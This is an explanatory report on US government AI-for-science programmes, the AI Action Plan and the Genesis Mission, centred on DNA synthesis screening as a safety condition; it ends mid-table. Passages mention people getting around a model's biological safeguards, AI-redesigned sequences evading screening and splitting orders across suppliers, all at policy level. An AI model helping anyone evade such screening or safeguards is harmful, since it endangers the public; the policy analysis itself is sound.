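# Government AI-for-science programmes and the safety conditions attached to them

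## The argument that faster science justifies advancing AI

Government AI-for-science programmes are public schemes that pay for artificial intelligence in scientific research, or that give researchers the data, computers and models they need to use it. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China have each adopted such policies since 2025. Their sponsors make much the same argument, that the state should help AI advance because AI will speed up scientific discovery, and discovery makes people healthier and richer. Taken narrowly, this acceleration rationale supports spending on laboratories and databases. Companies and governments also use it more broadly to justify building better frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT. Frontier AI brings risks that a better microscope does not, so it matters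 which version of the argument a programme rests on and whether its support comes with safety conditions.

### The steps of the argument

Set out in order, the rationale goes like this:

1. Scientific discovery brings large benefits.
2. Discovery has become costly, in that each advance takes more people and money than it once did.
3. AI makes discovery faster.
4. More capable general-purpose AI will make it faster still.
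5. So the state should push AI forward, because delay costs lives or cedes the lead to a rival.

The first four are empirical claims that evidence could in principle overturn, though the fourth is also a forecast. The last is mostly a value judgement. No experiment can settle how much danger a faster cancer treatment is worth, or how bad it would be for another country to get there first. But it also depends on two factual assumptions, that public support would speed AI up beyond what companies are already doing and that a rival is close.

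Few people dispute that discovery brings economic benefits. Paul Romer won a Nobel prize for explaining why, and the magazine Asterisk set out his reasoning plainly in 2025. A firm that builds a second car factory must pay for new workers and machines, but it can reuse the car designs and the idea of an assembly line for free. Everyone can use an idea at the same time. A steady supply of new ideas can therefore keep an economy growing when adding machines alone would produce smaller and smaller gains.

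### Are ideas getting harder to find?

If growth depends on ideas, a rising price for ideas is a serious matter. The main source for that worry is Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They start from a simple relation:

growth rate of productivity = research productivity × number of researchers

Economists can measure research productivity by dividing the growth rate by the number of researchers. Computer chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, a growth rate of roughly 35% a year. Bloom and his co-authors calculated from chip firms' research spending that the effective number of researchers was 18 times larger in 2014 than in 1971. Because the growth rate held steady, each researcher contributed one eighteenth as much to it in 2014 as in 1971, a fall of about 7% a year.

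The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. A chapter in a book from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that does economic research, shows this with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed roughly level while yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 bushels to about 150. Researchers were as productive at the end as at the start if progress is measured in bushels, but percentage growth slowed from 1.5% to 1.0% a year, so by that measure their productivity fell by a third. The choice of measure matters much more for chips. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies density more than a million times, so the number of transistors that each researcher added to a chip in a year rose enormously. Bloom and his co-authors use percentages because, in the growth models they test, a constant number of researchers should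 produce constant percentage growth. But this makes "harder to find" a claim about sustaining exponential growth, which is a demanding standard.

Other economists have measured ideas more directly. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed American firms' patents over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input had risen. Asterisk, writing about an earlier version of the paper, reported that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen 50% since 1977, though the data are noisy enough to rule out only a large fall. The number of patents per research dollar that later inventions built on tripled. However, the part of firms' growth that did not come from their patents fell. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, also found that the returns to research in US manufacturing rose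 sharply between 1976 and 2018.

A patent is a legal claim and only a rough measure of an idea, so these papers do not refute Bloom and his co-authors outright, but they do change what one should expect from AI. If ideas have become scarce, AI that does the work of many researchers would address the shortage. If firms still find ideas but markets are slow to take them up, which is Asterisk's reading, then markets would be slow to take up AI-assisted discoveries too, and incomes would rise less than one would expect from the number of discoveries. Easier discovery would be welcome in either case. The claim that discovery has become harder mainly adds urgency, and the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests.

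### Specialised tools and frontier AI

People usually cite AlphaFold as proof that AI speeds up science. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built it to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Hassabis and Manyika (2026), both Google executives, credit it with solving a 50-year-old problem. Biologists used to work out shapes with powerful microscopes, and a handful of proteins could take most of a doctorate. In July 2021 DeepMind released predicted shapes for every protein in the human body.

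The reasons for AlphaFold's success matter for policy because cancer is a different sort of problem. As Transformer, a publication about AI, explained in 2026, DeepMind could train on the Protein Data Bank, a huge store of clean, standardised protein structures that biologists had already assembled. The answer was always a shape, and laboratories already had ways of checking it. Cancer covers more than 200 diseases, nobody has a data bank for them, and a treatment might be anything from a small molecule to a living cell. Measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so researchers cannot watch the same tumour cell change over time.

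AlphaFold is therefore a good reason to fund more tools like it, and perhaps a better reason to fund more data banks. It gives little support to the claim that governments should help companies build more capable general models. Someone can believe that AI speeds up science and support every specialised tool, yet oppose a push for frontier AI without contradiction.

The programmes also fund systems that fall between single-purpose tools and frontier models. A scientific foundation model is a large model trained on scientific data, such as protein structures, that others can adapt to many tasks in the field. David Turk, then deputy US energy secretary, asked people to imagine a ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024). An AI agent carries out a task of many steps by itself, using software or instruments.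 To find a better battery material, for example, it might read the literature, pick candidates, run simulations and write up the results. In an autonomous laboratory, AI chooses the experiments, robots run them, and the results guide the next choice. The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) describes a mobile robot chemist in Liverpool that ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a new catalyst without human intervention. All of these systems need compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, such as time on a national laboratory's supercomputer.

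The case for general AI needs a separate argument, and the clearest is in Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells frontier models, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. He pictures AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs robots or people to run them, and invents new methods of measurement, rather than as a tool for analysing data. On his account, much of biology's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a technique such as gene editing. He believes that many more talented researchers could raise that rate tenfold or more, because a small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and because many of the discoveries came late. Biologists knew of the bacterial system behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise it could be used to edit genes.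 He also argues that most such discoveries do not depend on one another, so a million copies of a model could pursue many at once.

Amodei acknowledges that cells and animals grow at their own speed, some data do not exist, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and clinical trials take years. He expects greater intelligence to overcome many of these obstacles in time, for instance by devising laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. His critics think the obstacles will remain the main limit on progress for much longer. Trey Ideker, who leads a cancer programme with US government funding, told Fortune (2025) that AI and big data could make "a massive dent" in cancer within eight years but that AI alone would not solve it, because the field has too little data linking genes, tissue and scans. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, model AI as a tool for searching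 vast numbers of combinations. In their model, the gains are larger in data-rich biology than in parts of physics where informative anomalies are rare.

Who is right depends on what limits progress in each field. Amodei's argument is strong where the limit is insight, and a more capable general model should help a great deal there. But when a drug trial has to measure five-year survival, a better model can improve the choice of drug without shortening the wait for results. A government that wants faster cures might therefore get more from paying for measurements than from paying for a bigger model. The answer will vary by field, so a policy that treats all of science alike will suit some fields badly.

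Even if frontier AI would speed up most of science, whether to hurry it depends on what people value. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her about a one in four chance of breast cancer. Transformer quotes her as willing to "wait a little longer for a cure" if the time makes the arrival of AI safer. Someone who has a tumour today may weigh it differently. Governments can also justify hurrying by pointing to a rival, but they can all do this at the same time, and each one's programme then gives the others a reason to hurry.

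### What may come attached to public support

A government that accepts the argument that faster science justifies advancing AI can still attach conditions to its support. AI-for-science programmes involve four kinds of arrangement, which officials tend to describe as "safe" or "responsible" AI even though they do different things. To see the differences, suppose a science ministry grants a university £10 million for an autonomous biology laboratory. The AI designs a new enzyme, the laboratory buys made-to-order DNA that codes for it, robots grow and test it, and the AI uses the result to choose the next design. The same equipment could produce a toxin, through malice or by accident.

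| Arrangement | What it is | In the invented grant | If the laboratory ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety condition | A requirement to reduce harm from AI or AI-aided research, which recipients must meet to get or keep money, compute or access | The ministry pays each year's instalment only if staff check every design against known toxins before the robots make it | The money stops |
| Security rule | A rule that protects data, models and facilities from theft or unauthorised use | The university must vet everyone with a login and keep the model on protected computers | The laboratory may lose the grant, but for failing to guard it |
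| Parallel safety spending | Public money for AI safety work that runs beside a programme without limiting it | The ministry pays a different university £1 million to study how AI-run laboratories go wrong | Nothing happens, because the laboratory owes that project nothing |
| General law | Legal duties that bind laboratories or AI developers whether or not they take public money | A statute requires a licence for work with dangerous pathogens, and synthesis screening: sellers of DNA must check what customers order and who they are | The regulator can fine or close it, even if it hands back the grant |

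Security rules are the easiest to mistake for safety conditions, since a laboratory can lose its support for breaking either. But even when everyone follows the security rules, a vetted scientist on a well-guarded computer can still ask the model for a toxin. President Trump's executive order of November 2025, which the Federal Register published as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), includes such security rules. It calls for cybersecurity standards, compliance with classification and export controls, and strict vetting of users of a new federal research platform. Vetting may help safety a little, by keeping out a would-be poisoner as well as a spy, but it does not require anyone to test what the AI might do when trusted people use it.

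A safety condition also has little force if no one inspects the laboratory's records or if the ministry would never actually stop paying. General law may protect the public better than a grant condition does, because it also applies to privately funded laboratories. But laboratories must obey the law whether or not they receive public support, so a programme's sponsors cannot take credit for those legal duties.

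### The American programmes of 2023 and 2024

The current American policies had forerunners. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, 90 days to start a shared pool of AI resources called the National AI Research Resource. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described it as a two-year pilot. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* announced the launch in January 2024 with ten other agencies and 25 outside partners, and promised researchers and teachers computing, data, models and training. Much of the support came as computing time, model access or credits instead of cash. FedScoop listed time on the Energy Department's Summit supercomputer and access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

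The Energy Department, which has 17 national laboratories, had a larger plan. In May 2024 it announced Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology, or FASST. In July the department promised to build the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems, including foundation models for discovering battery materials and advancing fusion (*DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). FASST needed Congress to appropriate money for it. *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* (Dabbs, 2024) reported that a Senate bill would have provided $2.4 billion a year. Utility Dive gave the term as five years, for a total of $12 billion. In November 2024 the department was still asking the public for comments, and Lockwood, who keeps notes on supercomputing, could find no schedule because FASST had no funding. The department had also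 promised to use the new systems to study how large AI models behave and to promote their safety. This would have been parallel safety spending, but it also depended on money from Congress.

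## The US AI Action Plan of July 2025

President Trump rescinded Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and three days later he signed another that called for a new plan. The White House published that plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), on 23 July. It contains more than 90 federal actions, according to Michele Hujber, writing for the innovation-policy organisation SSTI, and they cover subjects from power lines to deepfakes. The plan gives directions to agencies but does not make law or appropriate money.

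### How the race, deregulation and science fit together

Three of the president's senior officials, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, signed the introduction. They argue that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. In their view, private companies drive innovation and regulation slows them down, so the government should remove it. They present scientific progress as a benefit of winning this competition. AI, they say, will help Americans discover materials, make new drugs and find new ways to harness energy, and they promise "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once".

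This is the broad version of the acceleration rationale, and it rests mainly on the claim that delay would give a rival the lead. The officials do not argue that discovery has become harder, and they do not estimate how much AI would speed it up.

The chapter on science (AGORA's archive copy, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) is more careful. It says general-purpose models show some promise in forming hypotheses and designing experiments, but that AI's predictions are of little use unless scientists can run many more experiments. Another chapter says the obstacle in the wider economy is often slow adoption by large organisations, especially in health care, rather than a shortage of good models. If both diagnoses are right, the country needs laboratories and willing hospitals at least as much as it needs better frontier AI, and lighter rules for the companies that build models would do little to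 provide either. The White House lists both complex regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk among the causes of slow adoption, which is a reason to write some rules as well as remove others.

The plan's deregulation is mostly a search for rules to cut. The White House's science office, OSTP, was to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hold AI back, and the budget office was to work with agencies to revise or repeal them. Under the plan, agencies that hand out discretionary AI funds should also consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. This condition on public support is the opposite of a safety condition, since a state could lose money only for regulating AI too much. The White House said it would not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but did not explain how an agency should distinguish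 them from burdensome ones.

### What the plan recommends for science

| Recommendation | Who acts | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Build automated laboratories that scientists can use over the internet, in fields from materials science to neuroscience | NSF, the Energy Department, the standards agency NIST and others | "Invest", with no sum |
| Support focused research organisations, which are independent teams that each tackle one scientific problem | No agency in particular | Long-term agreements, with no sum |
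| Give researchers credit for good public datasets when they apply for new grants | No agency in particular | Needs little |
| Make federally funded researchers disclose datasets that AI models use in their work, unless the data are proprietary or sensitive | No agency in particular | Needs little |
| Recommend minimum quality standards for scientific data used to train AI | A subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal science | No sum |
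| Set up secure computers for work on restricted federal data | NSF and the Energy Department | No sum |
| Sequence the genomes of life on federal lands, partly to train biological foundation models | The same council, with several agencies | "Explore" only |
| Widen access to the National AI Research Resource | NSF, with technology companies | Partly in-kind contributions from companies |
| Study interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with CAISI and NSF | A new programme, with no sum |

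None of these recommendations comes with a dollar figure, so agencies would have to find the money in existing budgets or ask Congress for it. In Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, Raj Korpan argued that the administration was undermining its own strategy by "gutting" NSF while relying on it for laboratories, testbeds and the shared research resource. This objection matters most for the laboratories, which are expensive to build and run, and less for the dataset rules, which agencies can write into grants they already make.

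The dataset recommendations also have the best evidence behind them. AlphaFold depended on the Protein Data Bank, and reviewers who reward data sharing give other fields a reason to build similar databases. The duty to disclose datasets is a real condition on federal research money, but it is meant to promote openness and does not make experiments safer. The recommendation on automated laboratories has no safety requirement of its own either, even though the plan calls for some of them to do biology and chemistry for users who may be working remotely.

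Interpretability means working out why a model produces the output it does. Control means keeping an AI system within set limits, and robustness means that it still works as intended when given inputs designed to fool it. The plan describes the inner workings of frontier AI as "poorly understood" and warns that the armed forces cannot rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. Besides the DARPA programme, it proposes a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems. This would be parallel safety spending if Congress or the agencies paid for it.

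### Testing frontier models

Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, leads the testing of frontier models for national security risks, above all the help they might give with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The rationale is that American models are the most advanced, so the dangers they show today indicate what adversaries will have later.

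CAISI is to do this "in partnership with frontier AI developers", so a company has to agree to take part. The plan also attaches no consequence to a bad result. A model that gave excellent advice on making a pathogen could still go on sale and win government contracts. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House told agencies to buy large language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". It could have made a safety test a condition of these purchases in the same way.

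The plan also asks CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems, help set security standards for data centres, advise agencies on running their own tests and gather researchers at least twice a year. It urges agencies to recruit leading AI researchers but gives CAISI no budget for any of these tasks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026, updated in mid-November), no federal statute yet gives any agency broad power to regulate AI. CAISI's tests therefore still depend on developers' cooperation.

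For now, frontier developers' binding duties come mainly from general laws in three states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main requirements, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), are that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A federal agency that followed the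 plan's advice on state regulation could count any of these laws against the state that passed it when awarding AI funding.

### The condition on buying DNA

The biosecurity chapter contains the plan's clearest safety condition. The White House wrote that AI could bring cures for new diseases but could also open new ways to make harmful pathogens. It therefore told agencies to require "all institutions receiving Federal funding for scientific research" to use DNA and RNA suppliers and synthesis machines with "robust nucleic acid sequence screening and customer verification procedures". The White House also wanted the government to enforce this requirement and stop relying on "voluntary attestation", which in practice meant a supplier's own word that it was screening. Melissa Hopkins gives the same wording in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*.

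The idea predates the plan. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the concern to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus from chemicals. Gene-synthesis companies began screening voluntarily in the following years, and AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* dates the first comprehensive federal guidance to 2010. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* introduced the funding condition in April 2024, giving research agencies 180 days to start requiring grant holders to buy only from suppliers that followed good screening practice.

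That framework rested on the same Biden order that Trump rescinded in January 2025, which left its standing in doubt. On 5 May 2025 Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The health department's preparedness office, ASPR, posted a notice on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that a new version would follow. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still could not establish whether one existed. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that this was 15 months after the deadline. Until then, the plan's main safety condition was a recommendation to strengthen a rule whose status was uncertain.

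#### How the new rule works

Take the invented enzyme laboratory from the previous section, move it to an American university and suppose that a federal life sciences grant pays for it. Once the rule is fully in force, in October 2027, it would work like this:

1. NIST writes the technical standards and keeps the official list of dangerous sequences. It also tests the screening services that check orders, partly by trying to get dangerous ones past them.
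2. The health department, working with the agriculture department, publishes a list of suppliers that meet the standards.
3. The laboratory orders DNA for the AI's new enzyme from a supplier on that list. The supplier verifies who the customer is and sends any order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, to a screening service that NIST has approved.
4. If the service flags the order, it reports it to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier reports any concern it cannot resolve and keeps its records for at least eight years.
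5. If the laboratory prints DNA on its own benchtop machine, the machine must refuse any job that an approved service has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.
6. If a researcher buys from an unlisted supplier, the laboratory can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole university.

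The last step strengthens the condition by tying compliance to payment under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, so a university that breaks the rule risks legal penalties. The checks are also tighter than under the 2024 framework. According to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, that framework had suppliers examine orders in stretches of 200 nucleotides, at least until October 2026, and let them choose their own software. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which advises research institutions on compliance, describes the main change as a move from suppliers vouching for themselves to verification by NIST.

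#### Whom it binds and what it misses

The rule applies to everyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another grant holder. The plan's wording was broader and included institutions with federal funding for any kind of science. A materials laboratory that occasionally buys DNA might not be covered by the rule if none of its grants count as life sciences funding.

The larger gap is that a company or wealthy amateur with no federal grant can buy from any supplier willing to sell. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but a firm that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening and can undercut those that do. An attacker who knows the rules would presumably look for a supplier that does not screen. Severance and Jordan note that the policy's drafters hoped to encourage screening of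 all orders but included no way to achieve it.

The rules on synthetic DNA also have technical gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in the journal Science, reports the views of three American researchers. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the rules because they make misuse harder, but warned that someone could buy many short pieces from different suppliers and join them up. The plan had recommended a system for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. This might catch such purchases, but only if suppliers also shared records of orders too short to screen. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rule for benchtop machines covers only new ones, while many older machines are already in laboratories. The government encourages manufacturers to buy these back or take them in exchange, but does not require it. Scientists can also alter existing DNA without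 ordering a sequence from scratch.

AI makes the sequence check less reliable. Screening services mostly look for sequences that resemble known dangers, and an AI design tool may be able to change a sequence until it no longer resembles them but still does the same harm. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST has acknowledged that current screening tools could miss novel sequences designed by AI. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that screening against lists will "likely fail to detect AI-generated agents over time". Customer checks help less with insiders than with outsiders. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some people it described as working scientists had got around the biological safeguards on its models, though it did not claim that they meant harm. A supplier would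 probably approve such customers, leaving only the sequence check to catch a dangerous order.

The rule also places its duties on suppliers and their customers. The plan's clearest safety condition therefore places no duties on the companies that build AI models or biological design tools, whose progress the plan is meant to speed up. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats DNA screening and laboratory regulation as one part of prevention, alongside the governance of general-purpose models, biological AI tools and biological data. The plan's condition deals with only the first of these parts.

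In July 2026 the White House issued a second, slightly broader policy under the May 2025 order. It sets rules for high-risk life sciences research, including dangerous gain-of-function experiments, which make a pathogen more harmful. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, as writing that some research was too risky to pursue and that researchers, institutions and funders would answer for reporting the risks of the rest. The rules apply when a scientist plans to make a dangerous agent that a computer has designed. They do not cover purely computational work, including the development of design software, unless it involves a country or other entity of concern. A laboratory may therefore train a model that can design such an agent but may not make the agent itself.

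#### What Congress could add

An executive policy is easier to undo than a statute, as the fate of Biden's order showed. This policy also makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". According to 王, Drew Endy of Stanford called the move to verified screening real progress, but told Science that NIST has a great deal to do quickly and may not get the money. If NIST falls behind, there will be few approved screening services and listed suppliers, and the government will face a choice between delaying the rule and letting research stall.

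The May 2025 order had already asked officials to propose legislation within 180 days to address the gap in private research. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) praised that step and urged Congress to extend screening beyond federally funded work. Bipartisan bills are now before the Senate (S. 3741) and the House (H.R. 10197). A bill that ARI (2026) summarised in January would have testers audit suppliers by trying to get past their screening, and would set fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies. It would also keep the funding condition, so a careless supplier would face both a fine and the loss of its federally funded customers. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* supports the federal Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act over separate state rules such as California's proposed AB 1864,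 because a buyer can easily order from another state.

Support for a law requiring DNA synthesis screening is unusually broad. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates, former security officials and DNA manufacturers in asking Congress to pass one. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise the letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies have something to gain from a rule that puts the checks on another industry's products. The manufacturers would bear the cost but signed too, probably because a universal rule would stop rivals from saving money by not screening.

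Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, names gridlock in Congress and industry capture of the rules as the main political dangers. She also partly answers Gronvall's complaint that the policy stops at the American border. If foreign suppliers must screen to sell in the United States, many may screen everywhere. Congress had passed none of these bills by mid-November, and any still pending will lapse when its term ends in early January 2027. Severance and Jordan hope sponsors will merge the two into one and pass it early in the next Congress.

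### Is the plan proportionate to the risk?

Business leaders liked the plan. In a statement collected by The American Presidency Project, Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, called it "quite strong" and praised its attention to AI's benefits. The Business Roundtable, a lobby group of chief executives, backed the plan's efforts on infrastructure and permits. Parts of the plan have support in both parties. Staff of the House Science Committee (2026) pointed out that many of its proposals, including more computing power for researchers and better AI evaluations, match those of an earlier House report that the Democrat Ted Lieu helped to produce. Universities were more guarded. *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan*, from the social science research association COSSA, described reactions as ranging from positive to "strictly objective".

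Korpan's criticism at Brookings went beyond NSF's budget to what he saw as the plan's turn away from safe and accountable AI and towards rapid deployment by private companies. The plan supports his point about deployment, since it calls for a "try-first" culture across American industry. It is less fair to say that the plan ignores safety, because it recommends research on interpretability, tests for weapons risks and a DNA rule stronger than Biden's. CSIS's criticism is narrower and harder to answer. It wants CAISI to test specialised biological design tools, including non-commercial ones, whereas the plan has CAISI focus mainly on frontier models. A small academic model may be better at designing proteins than any chatbot, even if it never counts as frontier AI.

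The best argument for the plan's light approach is that an AI-designed pathogen is harmless until someone makes it. The Congressional Research Service notes that many such designs may not work. If making one requires a DNA supplier or a synthesis machine, the government can put its checks there instead of restricting the models, without hindering science much. If that argument holds, private buyers are the most urgent gap to close, and the bills in Congress would do more for safety than new rules for AI companies.

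Supplier screening is a safeguard only for biology, and only while it keeps up with what AI can design. The plan also names cyberattacks as a danger of frontier AI, but a hacker does not need to order physical parts from a supplier who could refuse the sale. The plan addresses that risk with voluntary testing by CAISI, warnings shared among companies and better defences for critical infrastructure.

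## The US Genesis Mission: what the order builds and who may use it

The AI Action Plan recommended automated laboratories, better datasets and shared computers for scientists, but put no single agency in charge of them. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order assigning much of this work to the Energy Department. The order launched the Genesis Mission, which aims to combine the department's supercomputers, data and laboratories into one AI system for science. Darío Gil, a former IBM research executive who is now the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, coordinates the other agencies.

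### The comparison with the Manhattan Project

The order, as printed in the Federal Register, calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which built the first atomic bombs. The comparison has some basis, since the department's national laboratories grew out of that project. However, the government ran and paid for the wartime project, which had a single goal. The Genesis Mission has dozens of goals and depends on companies that choose to take part. The order commits no funding, as McKenzie reported in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (2025). The order uses the phrase "subject to available appropriations", or a close variant, seven times.

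Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) point out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that a president cannot create new funding or legal powers by executive order. They add that this order gives specific tasks only to the Energy Department, and they expected cooperation between agencies to depend on Congress. Other agencies have joined anyway. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that about 15 were taking part by late November 2026, while the department counts 20.

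The order uses both versions of the acceleration rationale. It opens by describing a "race for global technology dominance" and promises to multiply the return on taxpayer-funded research. Most of its text follows the narrow version, treating AI as a tool for particular sciences. But it also promises "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", so better AI is one of the mission's aims as well as a means to discovery.

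The order sets no numerical target, but the department promised in its launch announcement, which McKenzie quotes, to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7% a year. By coincidence, Bloom and his co-authors found that research productivity in computer chips was falling at about the same rate. If the department measured productivity their way, it would have to stop a decline of that size and then achieve equally fast growth.

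### The six parts of the platform

The main thing the order builds is the American Science and Security Platform. It has six parts:

1. High-performance computing, from the national laboratories' supercomputers to secure commercial clouds.
2. AI agents and related software that explore possible designs, evaluate experiments and automate routine work.
3. Predictive models, simulations and tools for improving a design.
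4. Scientific foundation models for each field that the mission covers.
5. Secure access to data, including federal, open and privately owned datasets and synthetic data from the department's own computers.
6. Equipment for experiments and manufacturing that AI can direct.

Computing is the most advanced part of the mission. *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026), a presentation from Idaho National Laboratory, puts the department's supercomputers at more than 4 zettaflops (four thousand billion billion operations a second) in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

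The platform would connect data, AI models and laboratories in a loop. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (2025) calls it a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform". Researchers first clean and label data from past experiments, then train a foundation model on them. An AI agent uses the model to direct an autonomous laboratory, whose results are added to the data.

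A loop like this can only run as fast as its slowest step, which for now may be the first. Gil told Wilkinson in November 2026 that it would still take a "huge amount of effort" to make existing datasets ready for AI, work that AlphaFold's builders did not have to do.

Two groups of laboratory teams do much of the building, according to *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*, a March 2026 slide presentation from the Department of Energy. The American Science Cloud connects data, models and computers so that a scientist at one laboratory can use another's without learning a new system. The Transformational AI Models Consortium develops reusable software, including agents, methods for preparing data and ways of evaluating models. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, funds further teams. The platform therefore has to work on both open and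 classified systems, according to the department's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*.

### The national challenges

The order told the department to list at least 20 "science and technology challenges of national importance" for the platform to work on. They had to span six fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and microelectronics. The department published 26 in February 2026 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges*, 2026). By November there were 33 (Department of Energy, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission*, 2026).

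Many of the challenges have ambitious targets. The March slides propose making decisions about the power grid 20 to 100 times faster and cutting the time needed to develop a new material from decades to months. The slides also show that little of the early work concerned medicine. Of the 17 challenges on which the department first invited research teams to apply for funding, only one was about biotechnology, and most of the others dealt with energy, physics, materials or computing. The department has since added health as a theme.

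#### Following critical minerals through the loop

The challenge called Securing America's Critical Minerals Supply shows how the loop is supposed to work. American manufacturers need metals such as samarium, which is used in strong magnets. Old magnets and industrial waste contain these metals, but they are hard to separate from the other metals mixed in with them. One method is selective precipitation, in which chemists adjust a solution until one metal turns solid and the rest stay dissolved. Finding the right conditions can take months or years of trial and error.

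The Department of Energy describes a system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that automates the search for better conditions for separating materials. AI agents plan a separation, automated equipment tries it, and the agents use the result to choose conditions for the next attempt. The laboratory has recovered high-purity magnesium from waste water, samarium from one kind of magnet and rare earth elements from another. The department expects the method to shorten the search to days.

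Pacific Northwest built this on its own software, SciLink, so its success is evidence for closed loops more than for the national platform. The platform would let such a system use other laboratories' data, models and supercomputers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is taking a different approach to the same challenge. Its team wants to learn why some proteins bind one metal and not another, then use AI to design new proteins that select rare earths. Researchers will make and test the designs and use the results to improve the next round. The search for magnet metals therefore now includes AI-aided protein design, for which safety rules matter much more than they do for precipitating magnesium.

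### What the department delivered by each deadline

The order set six main deadlines. In early 2026, as some approached, an Energy Department official said the agency would meet its goals "on an ongoing basis", according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*.

| Due | Task | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days (23 January 2026) | Send the White House at least 20 challenges | The department published 26 on 12 February, within the 30 further days that the order allowed for review |
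| 90 days (22 February) | Identify computing, storage and networks that the mission could use | The March slides name the main supercomputers and 17 infrastructure partners |
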